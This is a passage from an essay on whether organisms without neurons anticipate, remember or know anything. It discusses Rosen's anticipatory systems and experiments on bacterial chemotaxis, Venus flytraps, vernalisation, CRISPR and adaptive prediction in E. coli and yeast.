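One might say the same about the enzyme in Rosen's example. The enzyme speeds up when a molecule attaches to it, which is ordinary chemistry, and calling this a model seems an exaggeration. The objection matters because Rosen claims that much, if not most, biological behaviour depends on models, at every level from molecules upwards. That claim is plausible only if very simple things can count as models.

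The third enzyme also has to speed up at the right time. If k₃ jumped from 1 to 2 as soon as A₀ doubled, the enzyme would remove A₂ faster before the extra material arrived, and A₂ would drop to about 7 within a minute and then recover. To hold A₂ steady, the enzyme's response has to include the same delay as the pathway. An enzyme that models what A₀ will lead to therefore differs from one that only reacts to A₀. Whether any real enzyme has the right delay is an empirical question.

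The commuting condition is still very easy to meet. If k₃ mirrors A₁, then A₁ also mirrors k₃, but nobody would call A₁ a model of the enzyme. Stepp and Turvey note that representation goes only one way, and they borrow a stricter test from the philosopher Ronald Giere, in which S uses X to represent W for the purposes P. One could say that the cell uses the enzyme's activity to represent A₁ for the purpose of keeping A₂ steady. Talk of use and purpose makes some sense here if natural selection shaped the enzyme's response because it kept A₂ steady, but it is harder to see what the word "represent" adds.

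Chrisley makes a related point that a stone does not become an anticipatory system because someone decides to see it as one. The equations have to describe what causes what inside the system. Rosen's enzyme meets this requirement, because changing how it responds to A₀ would change what happens to A₂.

Other biologists and philosophers are strict even about more modest words, such as *regulation*. *Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) sets out conditions for regulation and distinguishes it from feedback and from keeping something constant. One of the paper's central ideas is decoupling, roughly that the part in control must be partly independent of the processes it controls. Forward activation may not be decoupled enough, since A₀ is both the signal and the raw material.

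The enzyme can therefore be a model in Rosen's technical sense, but that sense is too weak to imply knowledge. Popper's notion of expectation had a similar problem, since a hedgehog's spines seemed to satisfy it. Rosen's definition is at least more demanding, because spines do not change in advance of an attack.

### Anticipation without a model

Some theorists think that organisms can anticipate without any model. The systems theorist Daniel Dubois calls anticipation *weak* if it comes from a model and *strong* if it comes from the system's ordinary working. Stepp and Turvey, who develop the idea, return to the baseball player. One way for a fielder to catch a ball without predicting where it will land is to watch how fast its image climbs and run so that it keeps climbing at a constant rate. If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will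 drop in front. A fielder who keeps correcting for this will be in the right place when the ball comes down.

Their most striking example involves two lasers. The first, the transmitter, receives some of its own light back after a delay τ, and this makes its output chaotic. The second, the receiver, gets light from the transmitter with almost no delay. If x is the state of the transmitter and y is the state of the receiver, then:

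dx(t)/dt = −a·x(t) − b·sin x(t − τ)

dy(t)/dt = −a·y(t) − b·sin x(t)

The receiver comes to run ahead of the transmitter, although it sends nothing back. The difference between the receiver's state now and the transmitter's state a time τ later is D = y(t) − x(t + τ). Subtracting the first equation, written for time t + τ, from the second gives dD/dt = −a·D. When a is positive, D shrinks towards zero, so the receiver ends up doing now what the transmitter will do later. Physicists have recorded this in real lasers.

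The receiver can anticipate the transmitter because the transmitter's present state helps determine what it will do after the delay, and the receiver gets that information sooner. Stepp and Turvey suspect that much biological anticipation works similarly, because anticipation is so widespread, even in the routine self-maintenance of single cells. Living things also have many delays, and other arrangements with delays produce the same effect.

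Whether the receiver lacks a model is debatable. Its behaviour matches the transmitter's future behaviour, so by the commuting condition it seems to *be* a model of the transmitter. Stepp and Turvey could answer that the receiver contains no separate part that it uses as a model. The two sides would then agree about what happens in the lasers and disagree mainly about what counts as a model.

The lasers anticipate very accurately but know nothing, which makes it hard to infer knowledge from anticipation. Similarly, a tree's chemistry may follow the shortening days with a lag that happens to suit the climate. The tree would then be ready for winter even if no part of it represented winter.

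### Memory as the model

Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *Anticipation, memory, and top-down causation in living systems*, argues that the model Rosen attributes to an organism is its memory. Many lifeless things also carry traces of their past, but a metal plate does nothing with the dent left by a blow. An organism uses its traces to adjust what it does. A swimming bacterium does this with its record of earlier concentrations, and yeast cells that have been through a mild stress survive a severe one better. Such traces are useful because conditions tend to recur. Dodig-Crnkovic also departs from Rosen in holding that anticipation comes in degrees.

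This makes Rosen's theory easier to test, since biologists can look for a particular trace and find out what happens without it. But an organism can use a trace without predicting anything. The hardened yeast cell, for example, may simply have some protection left over from the first stress. Chrisley's equations have separate terms for memory traces and anticipations, and he suggests that a state is an anticipation because of how it guides behaviour.

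Dodig-Crnkovic's thesis is also very hard to refute, because it counts DNA as memory. A tree that inherits its response to short days then has a memory of winters that only its ancestors went through, which is close to Popper's claim that inherited adaptations are expectations. At its broadest, the thesis covers sets of chemical reactions that keep one another going. Dodig-Crnkovic writes that these "anticipate" (the quotation marks are in the original) a continued supply of ingredients. The same could be said of a candle flame, since it needs a continued supply of oxygen.

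### When the organism changes what it anticipates

Soto-Astorga and Letelier ask a different question, which is how an organism comes to have a model that fits its surroundings. They list four conditions for A to be an anticipatory system with respect to B:

1. A contains a model M that captures some aspects of B, and M influences the rest of A but not the other way round.
2. The present state of M encodes a later state of B.
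3. A acts on B through effectors, guided by M's predictions.
4. M helps to preserve some property of A, such as its organisation.

They argue that every living cell meets all four conditions, with its network of signalling molecules and gene regulation serving as M. The first condition fits poorly with their claim that the cell's activity constantly reshapes this network.

The second condition is the crucial one, and Soto-Astorga and Letelier base their case for it on speed. Signals inside a cell take milliseconds to seconds and changes in gene activity take minutes, while the surroundings usually change over minutes to hours or more. They infer that the network is running ahead of the environment. But a network can respond quickly without predicting anything. A thermometer responds within minutes to weather that changes over hours, yet it shows only the present temperature. Soto-Astorga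 and Letelier do recognise that following a predictable course isn't enough for anticipation, since a falling rock does not anticipate the ground. They think an organism differs from the rock because its internal network selects which sequence of actions to start. That is a real difference, but a purely reactive network could also select actions, based on current conditions.

Their more original proposal concerns the environment. Rosen's test of a good model, which he called concordance, is that the state it predicts for a later time matches the state that actually comes about. This treats the future as something that will happen whatever the organism does. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana emphasised that organisms and their surroundings change each other over a long history, which he called structural coupling. The early bacteria that first released oxygen, for example, were giving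 off what was then a poison, and later organisms came to depend on it. Soto-Astorga and Letelier therefore describe a loop:

s(t + h) = σ(μ(π(s(t)), m(t)))

Here s is the organism's internal signal and m is the state of its surroundings. The organism selects an action, π, based on the signal. The action changes the surroundings as μ describes, and the senses, σ, turn the result into the next signal. The model is good if this loop settles into a stable, recurring pattern, so that the organism's actions keep producing surroundings in which its model works. In mathematics, a fixed point is a state that a process leads back to itself. Soto-Astorga and Letelier replace Rosen's matching condition with a fixed-point condition of this sort. When the fit breaks down, the organism may be able to restore it by restructuring its network, which they regard as learning.

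They acknowledge that mathematicians don't yet know when such fixed points exist or whether they are stable, but they take the survival of organisms as proof that some exist. Survival shows that organisms and their surroundings can stay compatible, but it doesn't show that this loop is the reason. The new condition also suits a beaver's pond much better than a tree's winter. Winter comes whatever the tree does, so Rosen's original condition is the right one for the tree.

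### From anticipation to knowledge

Rosen's definition meets one of the requirements for a rudimentary kind of knowledge-that, because it guarantees that a prediction guides behaviour. It also explains how error is possible, since what the model predicts may not happen.

Rosen's theory doesn't settle what a prediction is about. Chrisley divides this problem into four questions: what makes a state an anticipation at all, which thing it concerns, which time it concerns, and what it predicts about that thing. A plant that goes dormant in August could be anticipating frost, weak sunlight or frozen soil, and perhaps not for any particular date. This resembles the dispute over whether magnetic bacteria detect north or low oxygen, except that the time is also uncertain. In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, Bickhard argues that representation, including the possibility of error, first arises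 from the anticipation involved in selecting actions. If he is right, anticipation does not need content from some other source. But his argument applies only to organisms that select between actions, and whether plants do so is disputed.

The definition also does not exclude luck. Rosen set aside whether a model is good, and even a good model can be right by accident. In the forward activation example, suppose that the new reaction drains half of A₁ as before, but a leak from elsewhere in the cell supplies ten units of A₂ a minute. The third enzyme is activated enough to process twenty units a minute, and twenty arrive, so A₂ stays at 10. This has the structure of a Gettier case. To count as knowledge, a prediction would have to come true because of the connection that the model relies on.

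Even a reliable and accurate prediction might not be a belief. The enzyme is both the model and the effector, so it cannot predict a surge without also preparing for it. Rosen's general scheme separates the model from the effectors, so one prediction can have different effects. A plant that predicted a drought might close the pores in its leaves or grow deeper roots, depending on how much water it had stored. Its prediction would be much more like a belief than the enzyme's is.

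## How organisms without neurons store and use traces of the past

If a plant prepares for drought because of something that happened to it weeks earlier, some physical change must have preserved the effect. Biologists can look for this change, called a memory trace. To identify one convincingly, they have to show that the event produces the trace, that the trace outlasts the event, and that altering the trace affects what the organism does later. The last step matters most because any event changes many things in a cell, and most of them make no difference to its later behaviour.

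A successful search for a stored trace shows how an organism's past affects what it does now, but not that the organism knows anything.

### How *E. coli* finds food

The most thoroughly studied trace is in *E. coli*. A cell is about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and swims with about six thin, corkscrew-shaped flagella. When their motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight "run" at about 20 micrometres per second. After a second or so, some of the motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a more or less random new direction.

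Berg (1988) explains in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* that the cell delays its next tumble when conditions are improving. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it, so the cell drifts towards food even though it cannot steer. Biologists call such movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis.

To move toward food, a bacterium has to detect whether the concentration is increasing. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that comparing the concentrations at the cell's two ends would be nearly hopeless. In a gradient that fades over 20 millimetres, the two ends differ by one part in 10,000. At a concentration to which bacteria still respond, only about 60 molecules of the attractant would be near each end at any moment, and that number would fluctuate by about 13 per cent.

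Researchers tested whether bacteria compare the present with the past by studying *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*. A mixing device raised the level of serine, an attractant, from zero to 0.76 millimolar in a fifth of a second, leaving the cells in a uniform solution. Cells that compared concentrations at their two ends would have found no difference and swum normally. Instead, they swam unusually smoothly, and after some changes of concentration they took as long as five minutes to return to normal. When the serine level suddenly fell, they tumbled constantly for several seconds. Two observers who did not know which change the cells had undergone correctly identified it in all 15 cases.

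### Methyl groups as a record of the last few seconds

The comparison works like this:

1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface, which makes an enzyme called CheA less active.
2. CheA adds phosphate to a messenger protein, CheY, and the phosphate-carrying form makes the motors reverse. When CheA is less active, the cell tumbles less.
3. A second enzyme, CheR, slowly attaches methyl groups (one carbon atom and three hydrogens) to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity again. A third, CheB, removes them when CheA is too active.

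Binding follows the current food concentration almost immediately, while methylation lags and so reflects the concentration a few seconds ago. CheA's activity depends on both. If the concentration stays constant, methylation catches up and the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling, however much food there is.

Berg describes how experimenters timed this. They fixed cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the whole cell, and gave them a puff of attractant lasting a fiftieth of a second. For about a second afterwards, the cells were more likely than usual to turn anticlockwise, the direction for running. For the next three seconds they were less likely to, and the two effects were equally large. A cell's chance of running therefore rises with the attractant it met in the last second and falls with the attractant it met in the three seconds before that.

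Mutants without CheR and CheB show the first effect but not the second. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports that these mutants had still not adapted 12 seconds after a small step increase in concentration. This kind of evidence is decisive because interfering with the trace removes the comparison but leaves the rest of the response in place.

### One swim up a gradient

Suppose a cell has spent three seconds around a spot where the food level is 100 units, and the level rises by one unit every 10 micrometres in one direction. The cell happens to run that way for a second, covering 20 micrometres and reaching a level of 102. Its average over the last second is 101, compared with 100 over the previous three seconds, so the difference is +1 and the next tumble becomes less likely. If it had run the other way, the difference would have been −1, but cells largely ignore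 gradual decreases, so it would have tumbled at its usual rate.

If improving conditions lengthen the average run from 1 second to 1.5, a run up the gradient covers 30 micrometres and a run down it covers 20. One run each way, with a tumble after each, takes 2.7 seconds and moves the cell 10 micrometres up the gradient. Real cells climb more slowly because most runs are at an angle to the gradient and collisions with water molecules keep turning the cell. In Berg's computer simulation, which included both effects, cells climbed an average of 1.7 micrometres per second, or about a millimetre in ten minutes.

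Without a record of the past, the cell's tumbling would depend only on the food level where it is. If it tumbled every two seconds on average at a level of 102, it would do so whether it was heading up or down. Crossing a strip 2 micrometres wide takes a tenth of a second, so about 5 per cent of the cells going through the strip in either direction would tumble there. If the cells started out evenly spread, with equal numbers heading each way, tumbling would turn back as many of one group as of the other, and they would stay evenly spread. With memory, 5 per cent might tumble going up and 10 per cent going down, which would shift the population towards the food.

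*Diffusive transport without detailed balance in motile bacteria* (Cates, 2012) shows that cells that swim at a constant speed and tumble instantly can gather somewhere only if their tumble rate at a given place depends on where they came from. Varying the tumble rate from place to place is not enough. *Bacterial chemotaxis considering memory effects* (2025) shows this dependence in a model with a sharp border between poor and rich water. Near the border, cells arriving from the poor side tumble less than cells going the other way, even though both are in the same surroundings.

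*Chemotaxis When Bacteria Remember* (2011) shows that some gathering is possible without memory, because real tumbles take time. For example, cells that tumbled twice as often in rich water would stay put more while in it. Given the run and tumble times above, they would be about 9 per cent more common there.

Ordinary *E. coli* relies on its methyl groups to drift up a gradient, but reaching food is not in itself proof of memory. Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, deleted the gene for CheR, and the cells no longer drifted up a gradient. They then let the mutants spread through soft agar and, each day for 30 days, started a new plate from the cells at the outer edge. One of the resulting lines drifted up a gradient about as well as the original strain, although its receptors still did not adapt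 within minutes. Its runs became longer both up and down the gradient, but more so going up. Simulated cells with this line's tumbling habits but no short-term memory drifted several times more slowly than the real ones, so nobody yet fully understands how the line does it.

### How reliable is the comparison?

*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of CheA's activity in single cells. They show that the bacteria sense chemicals much less accurately than physics allows, though biophysicists had long suspected that bacteria come close to that limit. In shallow gradients, the signal inside the cell carries roughly a hundredth of the information available from the molecules arriving at its surface. In a gradient a centimetre long, a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no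 question whose two answers are equally likely.

A signal that supplies a hundredth of a bit about a yes-or-no question gives the right answer only about 56 times in 100. So in a shallow gradient, the cell's internal signal that food is increasing is right only slightly more often than chance, which is not reliable enough to count as knowledge on a reliabilist account. The climb as a whole is much more dependable, because it adds up hundreds of slightly biased runs. This fits the claim that the bacterium knows *how* to find food better than the claim that it knows, at any moment, *that* food lies ahead.

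The cell may not need to do better. According to *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026), an ideal cell that used all the available information would climb a gradient only a few times faster. Steeper gradients also provide more information, so the bacterium's individual judgments become more accurate near food.

### The Venus flytrap's count

The Venus flytrap is a better candidate for reliable detection, because a mistake costs it a good deal. Shutting a trap and digesting the contents takes energy, and a falling twig is not worth it. The plant responds in stages:

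1. An insect bends one of the trigger hairs inside the trap. This sets off an action potential, a brief electrical pulse like those in nerves, which spreads across the trap.
2. The calcium level inside the trap's cells rises and then slowly falls. The trap stays open.
3. If a second pulse comes within about 30 seconds, the calcium reaches a higher level and the trap snaps shut in about a tenth of a second.
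4. The struggling insect sets off more pulses. After more than three, glands in the trap switch on genes for digestive enzymes.

In 2020 Hiraku Suda, Mitsuyasu Hasebe and colleagues gave flytraps a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium. They touched a hair and filmed a glow that spread from it into the leaf and then faded. A second touch made the leaf glow more brightly, and the trap closed once the glow passed a certain level.

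Calcium in a Venus flytrap behaves like water in a leaky bucket. Suppose each pulse adds 10 units of calcium, half the calcium drains away every 15 seconds, and the trap shuts at 12.5 units. A second pulse after 10 seconds brings the level to about 16, and the trap closes. If the second pulse comes after a minute, the level stays below 11 and the trap stays open. These numbers are invented, but they show how a plant can respond to two pulses in quick succession without representing the number two.

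Whether the trap closes depends on the number of electrical pulses rather than touches, since a single slow bend of a hair can set off two pulses and close it. The film shows that calcium behaves as the trace should, but this is weaker evidence than changing the calcium and observing how the trap responds.

There is evidence of the stronger kind for the digestive stage. In 2016 Jennifer Böhm, Rainer Hedrich and colleagues touched the hairs different numbers of times and found that the activity of the enzyme genes increased with the number of touches. Jasmonates, a family of plant hormones, carry the signal. Hedrich's group had already shown in 2011 that applying jasmonates to an untouched trap makes it release digestive juices. In effect, the trap responded to an artificial copy of the trace that a struggling insect leaves.

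### How a plant registers a winter

Vernalisation, the process by which prolonged cold enables a plant to flower, works over months. Many plants that germinate in autumn need weeks of cold before they will flower, which keeps them from flowering during a mild spell in November. Geneticists have worked out the mechanism mainly in thale cress, a small weed. In autumn, the seedling's *FLC* gene produces a protein that blocks flowering. Prolonged cold switches the gene off, and it stays off in spring.

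The plant records the length of the cold in the proportion of its cells that have switched *FLC* off, not in any single cell. In 2011 Andrew Angel, Martin Howard, Caroline Dean and colleagues found that each cell switches the gene off completely, at an unpredictable time, rather than turning it down gradually. They attached a marker that stained cells blue where the gene was active, and after a few weeks of cold the roots were a patchwork of blue and unstained cells. If, for illustration, a fifth of the remaining active copies switched off each week, 59 per cent would be off after four weeks and 83 per cent after eight.

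The trace again consists of methyl groups, this time on the proteins that the DNA is wound around. During the cold, a group of proteins places these marks on a short stretch of *FLC*. When warmth returns, the marks spread along the gene, and dividing cells copy them. Plants with a defective *VRN2* gene turn *FLC* down during the cold but do not keep it down once warmth returns.

In 2015 Scott Berry and colleagues, including Dean and Howard, gave plants two copies of *FLC* with markers of different colours. In some cells one copy was on and the other off, and their daughter cells inherited the same combination. Something dissolved in the cell would have affected both copies, so each copy must carry its own record.

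The trace can also last for months before it has any effect. Biennial henbane needs cold and then long days to flower. In the 1940s the German botanists Georg Melchers and Anton Lang chilled henbane and then kept it in short days for months. It did not flower until they gave it long days.

### Traces that last for generations

Thale cress resets *FLC* in its seeds, so each generation has to go through its own winter. Some microbes pass their traces on to their descendants. Many bacteria have stretches of DNA, known as CRISPR, where they store short fragments of DNA from viruses that have attacked them. The cell makes copies of these fragments and uses them to recognise and cut up matching DNA if the virus returns. Dodig-Crnkovic cites this as a case where the organism's model of its surroundings is written into its genome.

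In 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues exposed a yoghurt bacterium to viruses and found that the survivors had added fragments of viral DNA to their own DNA. Inserting such fragments experimentally made the bacteria resistant, and removing them ended the resistance. This record is so specific that a virus can sometimes escape because a single letter of its DNA has changed. The record can also be wrong, because a cell occasionally stores a piece of its own DNA and then attacks itself.

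The record also bears on whether inherited knowledge belongs to the individual. A bacterium can inherit the viral fragment from an ancestor that encountered the virus, much as an apple tree inherits its response to autumn. But the fragment came from that encounter rather than from gradual natural selection among random mutations.

Stress priming in yeast is less precise. Yeast cells exposed to a mild dose of salt can survive a dose of hydrogen peroxide that would kill most untreated cells, and their descendants keep some of this resistance for four or five generations. In 2012 Qiaoning Guan, Audrey Gasch and colleagues traced the resistance largely to catalase, an enzyme that breaks down peroxide. The cells make catalase in response to the salt, and it lasts so long that they pass it on to their descendants. If each division halves the amount per cell, about 3 per cent is left after five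 divisions.

A yeast cell can also keep a trace that it does not pass on to its daughters. *On Having No Head* (Baluška and Levin, 2016) describes budding yeast cells that detect the scent of a potential mate, stop dividing and fail to reach the mate. They then ignore the scent and resume dividing. The protein clumps that preserve this change stay in the mother cell when it buds, so its daughters still respond to the scent.

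### Dents, creases and traces that organisms use

Dodig-Crnkovic's distinction between a dent in metal and a trace that an organism *uses* seems right, but it needs a definition of "use".

To count as memory, a trace must do more than affect what happens later. A creased sheet of paper also folds more easily along the crease. Baluška and Levin define memory as a change in internal structure that comes from experience, is specific to the stimulus and alters later responses. The crease arguably fits this definition, since it lies exactly where the paper was folded. The yeast's catalase fits less well, because the yeast makes it in response to salt but it protects against peroxide.

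A better definition is based on function. An organism uses a trace if it has machinery for making or responding to the trace, and natural selection kept that machinery because the trace made later behaviour fit the circumstances better. CheR and CheB meet this definition, as do the proteins that mark *FLC*. Creased paper does not, because nothing in it was selected for the benefits of creasing. Yeast's catalase is a borderline case, since selection presumably favoured making it under stress, but its persistence for generations may be a side effect of its durability.

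Not every lasting state is a trace of the past. Keegstra, Avgidis and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous switching in a protein signalling array reveals near-critical cooperativity*, studied *E. coli* mutants without the methylation enzymes. In some of them, thousands of receptor and enzyme molecules flipped together between fully on and fully off, staying in each state for around a minute, although nothing outside the cell had changed. The long "on" periods recorded no past event, though someone who saw only one of them might take it for a memory of food. In normal cells, methylation helps to prevent such slow switching.

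### Lyon's case for the cognitive cell

The Australian philosopher Pamela Lyon draws a bolder conclusion from such mechanisms, arguing in *The cognitive cell* (2015) that bacteria have at least eight cognitive capacities, including perception, memory, learning and communication. Microbiologists already write that bacteria "decide" and "eavesdrop", and Lyon holds that such language is not wholly metaphorical. In her view, bacteria do things that researchers readily call cognitive in animals.

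One of Lyon's examples concerns *Bacillus subtilis*, which forms tough spores when it starves. Experimenters grew the bacteria in richer or poorer broth and then moved them all into the same starvation medium. Cells from the poorer broth grew quickly and soon made an enzyme for digesting scraps, while cells from the richer broth did neither for many hours. Some effects of the earlier diet lasted up to 36 hours, but cells raised on different food differ in many ways, and the results as Lyon reports them do not identify one trace as responsible.

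*E. coli* cells that had been short of phosphate for 45 minutes, then had plenty for an hour, responded faster to a second shortage than cells that had never gone short. The faster response went along with a build-up of the proteins that detect and signal the shortage.

Lyon complains that scientists measure cognition against the human case, which they do not do with other biological functions. Research on respiration also began with people, but biologists went on to find a chemical process that organisms share very widely. The comparison only partly helps her case, because the traces in this section share a role rather than a chemistry. They include methyl groups on receptors, a surge of calcium and stored viral DNA. Lyon does point to molecular parallels, such as related signalling enzymes in bacteria and humans, but cells use those enzymes for many purposes.

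She acknowledges that the answer depends on how broadly one defines the terms. In her table of definitions, memory in the broad, biological sense is "retention of information about a state of affairs for a non-zero period". That definition would include the dent. Her description of the bacterial toolkit is better, because it adds that the organism adjusts its senses according to what it retains. The narrow, human sense requires that the information be independent of any immediate stimulus. *E. coli*'s methyl groups hardly meet that standard, because they start to change as soon as the food level does. The chilled henbane, which kept its record of the cold through months of short days, comes much closer.

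### Is use enough for the memory that knowledge needs?

On a common view, memory preserves knowledge but does not create it. A person who remembers that the shop shuts at six, for example, usually learned this earlier and has kept the knowledge since. If so, a trace in a bacterium could be a memory in this sense only if the bacterium knew something when the trace formed, and explaining how the trace lasts cannot show that it did.

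Memory also contributes to knowledge by providing something to compare the present with. Someone who hears a tune go up has to retain the previous note for a moment to compare it with the new one, but they can know that the tune is rising without recalling the earlier note or knowing which one it was. *E. coli*'s methyl groups play the same part as the retained note. The candidate for knowledge is therefore the state that the trace helps to produce, the signal that food is increasing, rather than the trace itself.

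That signal can be wrong. Macnab and Koshland's cells swam as if conditions were still improving well after the serine concentration had stopped rising. In an experiment that Berg describes, an enzyme slowly produced an attractant throughout a dish, so that the level rose equally everywhere. The cells made longer runs in every direction. The concentration was increasing, as the signal indicated, but no direction was better than any other, so the signal was wrong if it means "this is the way to go".

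Some philosophers have argued that remembering does not require belief. In 1966 C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher described a painter who paints a farmyard he thinks is imaginary. He is accurately painting one he saw as a child, and a trace of that experience guides his painting. They held that he remembers the farmyard although he believes he made it up. This slightly strengthens the case that simple organisms can remember, since it makes one kind of belief unnecessary. But Martin and Deutscher also held that remembering requires a past experience, such as seeing the farmyard, as well as a trace of it.

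Most of these traces differ from anything like belief in how little the organism can do with them. Lyon borrows Millikan's term "pushmi-pullyu" for bacterial signals because they indicate a condition and direct a response at once. The two plants can do slightly more with their traces. Hedrich's group found that flytraps short of water are less sensitive to touch, so the effect of a given number of touches depends on the plant's state. In henbane, the record of cold leads to flowering only in combination with long days. But each trace still affects only one kind of act, trapping in the flytrap and flowering in the henbane. A gardener who remembers a long winter, by contrast, can use that memory to decide when to sow beans or to explain why the rosemary died.

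## Experiments on anticipation in microbes and plants

A plant that closes its leaf pores when its soil dries out is reacting to drought, whereas one that closed them while its own soil was still wet, because a neighbour had run short of water, would be anticipating drought. The two responses look the same, so researchers have to find out when the response starts, what triggers it and whether it helps with a later event.

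Deans (2021), in *Biological Prescience*, distinguishes anticipation from reaction mainly by timing. An organism usually needs time to deal with a problem, because it has to switch on genes, make enzymes and get them to the right place. An organism that only reacts does all of this while the problem is already harming it, whereas one that anticipates does at least some of it beforehand. Deans adds that the trigger can be an indirect cue, which may have no chemical connection with the problem but tends to come before it. Preparing also uses energy, so natural selection will favour it only if, on average, the benefit outweighs the energy used.

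Microbiologists have added a test from Ivan Pavlov's work on dogs. A dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell eventually stops if no food follows. That gives four signs of anticipation:

1. The response begins before the condition it serves.
2. A cue sets it off, and the response is no use for dealing with the cue itself.
3. Organisms that respond do better when the condition follows.
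4. The response weakens if the cue and the condition stop going together.

Biologists often notice the second sign first, because the response looks pointless. Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, give the example of a microbe that increases its iron uptake when iron is plentiful.

Deans applies the idea very broadly, including to hormesis, in which a small dose of a poison leaves an organism healthier than no dose at all. Deans suggests that the organism is over-preparing for a larger dose, but points out that the benefit appears even when the larger dose never comes. A response that helps when the prediction is false does not show the third sign, and Deans accepts that counting hormesis as anticipation would require more data.

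### Warmth before low oxygen

*E. coli* lives in the guts of mammals and in soil and water. When an animal swallows it, the cell warms to 37 °C at once but still has oxygen for a while. Switching to living without oxygen is slow and takes a lot of energy, so a cell could benefit from starting the switch when it warms up, before the oxygen runs out.

In 2008 Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested this by warming cultures from 25 °C to 37 °C while keeping them well supplied with oxygen. The bacteria turned down genes for using oxygen and turned up genes for an enzyme that suits low-oxygen conditions. Across the whole genome, the effects of warming resembled those of an actual loss of oxygen, with a correlation of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlations were −0.06 for ultraviolet light and 0.11 for osmotic stress, which upsets a cell's water balance, so the cells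 were not responding to every disturbance alike.

Evolution can quickly break the link between the two sets of genes, so no chemical constraint can require it. The researchers reversed the natural pairing by raising the oxygen level 40 minutes after each rise in temperature and removing the oxygen 40 minutes after each fall. In fewer than a hundred generations, the correlation (measured 44 minutes after warming) dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, and the bacteria came to grow more than 50 per cent faster in warm, oxygen-rich conditions.

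The experiment shows the first, second and fourth signs of anticipation. The evidence for the third is weaker because the researchers did not test whether ordinary bacteria do better when low oxygen follows warmth. They also conceded that some other feature of the bacterium's life might explain the link. One possibility is that cells encounter the same pairing outside the gut, such as in a pond on a hot day, because warm water holds less oxygen than cold water.

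In the warm, well-aired flask, the cells prepared for an oxygen shortage that did not happen. On Millikan's theory this looks like misrepresentation, since preparing helped their ancestors only when oxygen was about to run out. But the mistake may not have been about the future. A loss of oxygen also switches on genes for coping with heat, even though in the gut the heat comes first. The cell might therefore treat either change as a sign that it is in a gut now. A response in only one direction would be better evidence that the cell has registered the order of events.

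### Lactose before maltose

Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found such a response in the same species. A bacterium passing through the gut meets lactose, the sugar in milk, near the start of the small intestine and maltose further along, about three hours later. According to Mitchell's doctoral thesis on the same research, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), lactose switched on the genes for digesting lactose and also, to a little over a third of their full level, the genes for digesting maltose. Maltose did not switch on the lactose gene.

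To test whether the early start helped, Mitchell grew some bacteria with lactose for three hours and others without it. He then moved equal numbers of both to maltose and compared the populations two and a half hours later. The bacteria grown with lactose first grew better, by a few per cent at most. Bacteria given maltose before lactose did not benefit, and neither galactose nor sucrose worked as a substitute for lactose. A strain with even a 2 per cent advantage on each trip through a gut would increase about sevenfold relative to its rivals over a hundred trips.

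Other bacteria had grown for 500 generations with plenty of lactose and no maltose. In all three lines that Mitchell examined, lactose had much less effect on the maltose genes, although the cells still responded normally to maltose. The change resembles a conditioned dog ceasing to salivate at a signal that no longer precedes food. It suggests that preparing for maltose puts the cells at a disadvantage when none arrives.

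The disadvantage of preparing early may also explain why the bacteria prepare only partially. In Mitchell's mathematical model, partial preparation works best when the wait is long and the benefit is not much greater than the disadvantage. Nobody has measured either inside a gut, so the model shows only that partial preparation would be reasonable there.

### Why the order of stresses matters in yeast

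Yeast in fermenting grape juice goes through stresses in a fairly regular order. The juice heats up, alcohol accumulates and the sugar runs low. The yeast then switches from fermentation to respiration, which exposes it to oxidative stress (damage from reactive forms of oxygen). Mitchell gave yeast a mild dose of one stress, then a severe dose of another, and counted the survivors.

Mild stress can protect yeast without any anticipation, because many kinds of harm switch on the same set of protective genes, known as the general stress response. But for every pair of stresses that Mitchell tested, protection was stronger in the order that occurs in winemaking. The general stress response doesn't explain this difference, since it should make heat protect against oxidative stress about as well as oxidative stress protects against heat. Mild heat followed by mild alcohol improved survival under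 severe oxidative stress 58-fold.

Mitchell tested 29 yeast mutants, each lacking one of the genes that heat switches on early. About two-thirds of them were more vulnerable than normal yeast to oxidative stress, but none was more vulnerable to heat. This is good evidence that the genes do little for a hot cell. It counts against another explanation of the one-way effect, that heat itself causes some oxidative damage, so yeast needs the protective genes as soon as it gets hot and is only reacting. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each mutant lacked only one gene, and other genes may have compensated for its loss.

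Mitchell also found that osmotic stress gave almost no protection against oxidative stress, which suggests that only stresses that usually come before oxidative stress protect against it. But in the experiments by Guan, Gasch and colleagues, mild osmotic stress from salt did protect yeast against oxidative stress from hydrogen peroxide. The results may differ because of the doses, the timing or the strains. Whatever the reason, the case against a general stress response depends more on the order of the stresses than on how specific the protection is.

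### How often do predictions like this succeed?

It is easy to invent an explanation afterwards for why a gene responds to a seemingly irrelevant cue, so a fairer test is to predict the responses first. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, looked up where seven nutrients are most plentiful along the gut and used this to predict which ones would prepare *E. coli* for which others. Measurements of gene activity matched 67 per cent of the predictions. If each gene's activity could only go up or down, guessing would be right half the time, so this is fairly modest support.

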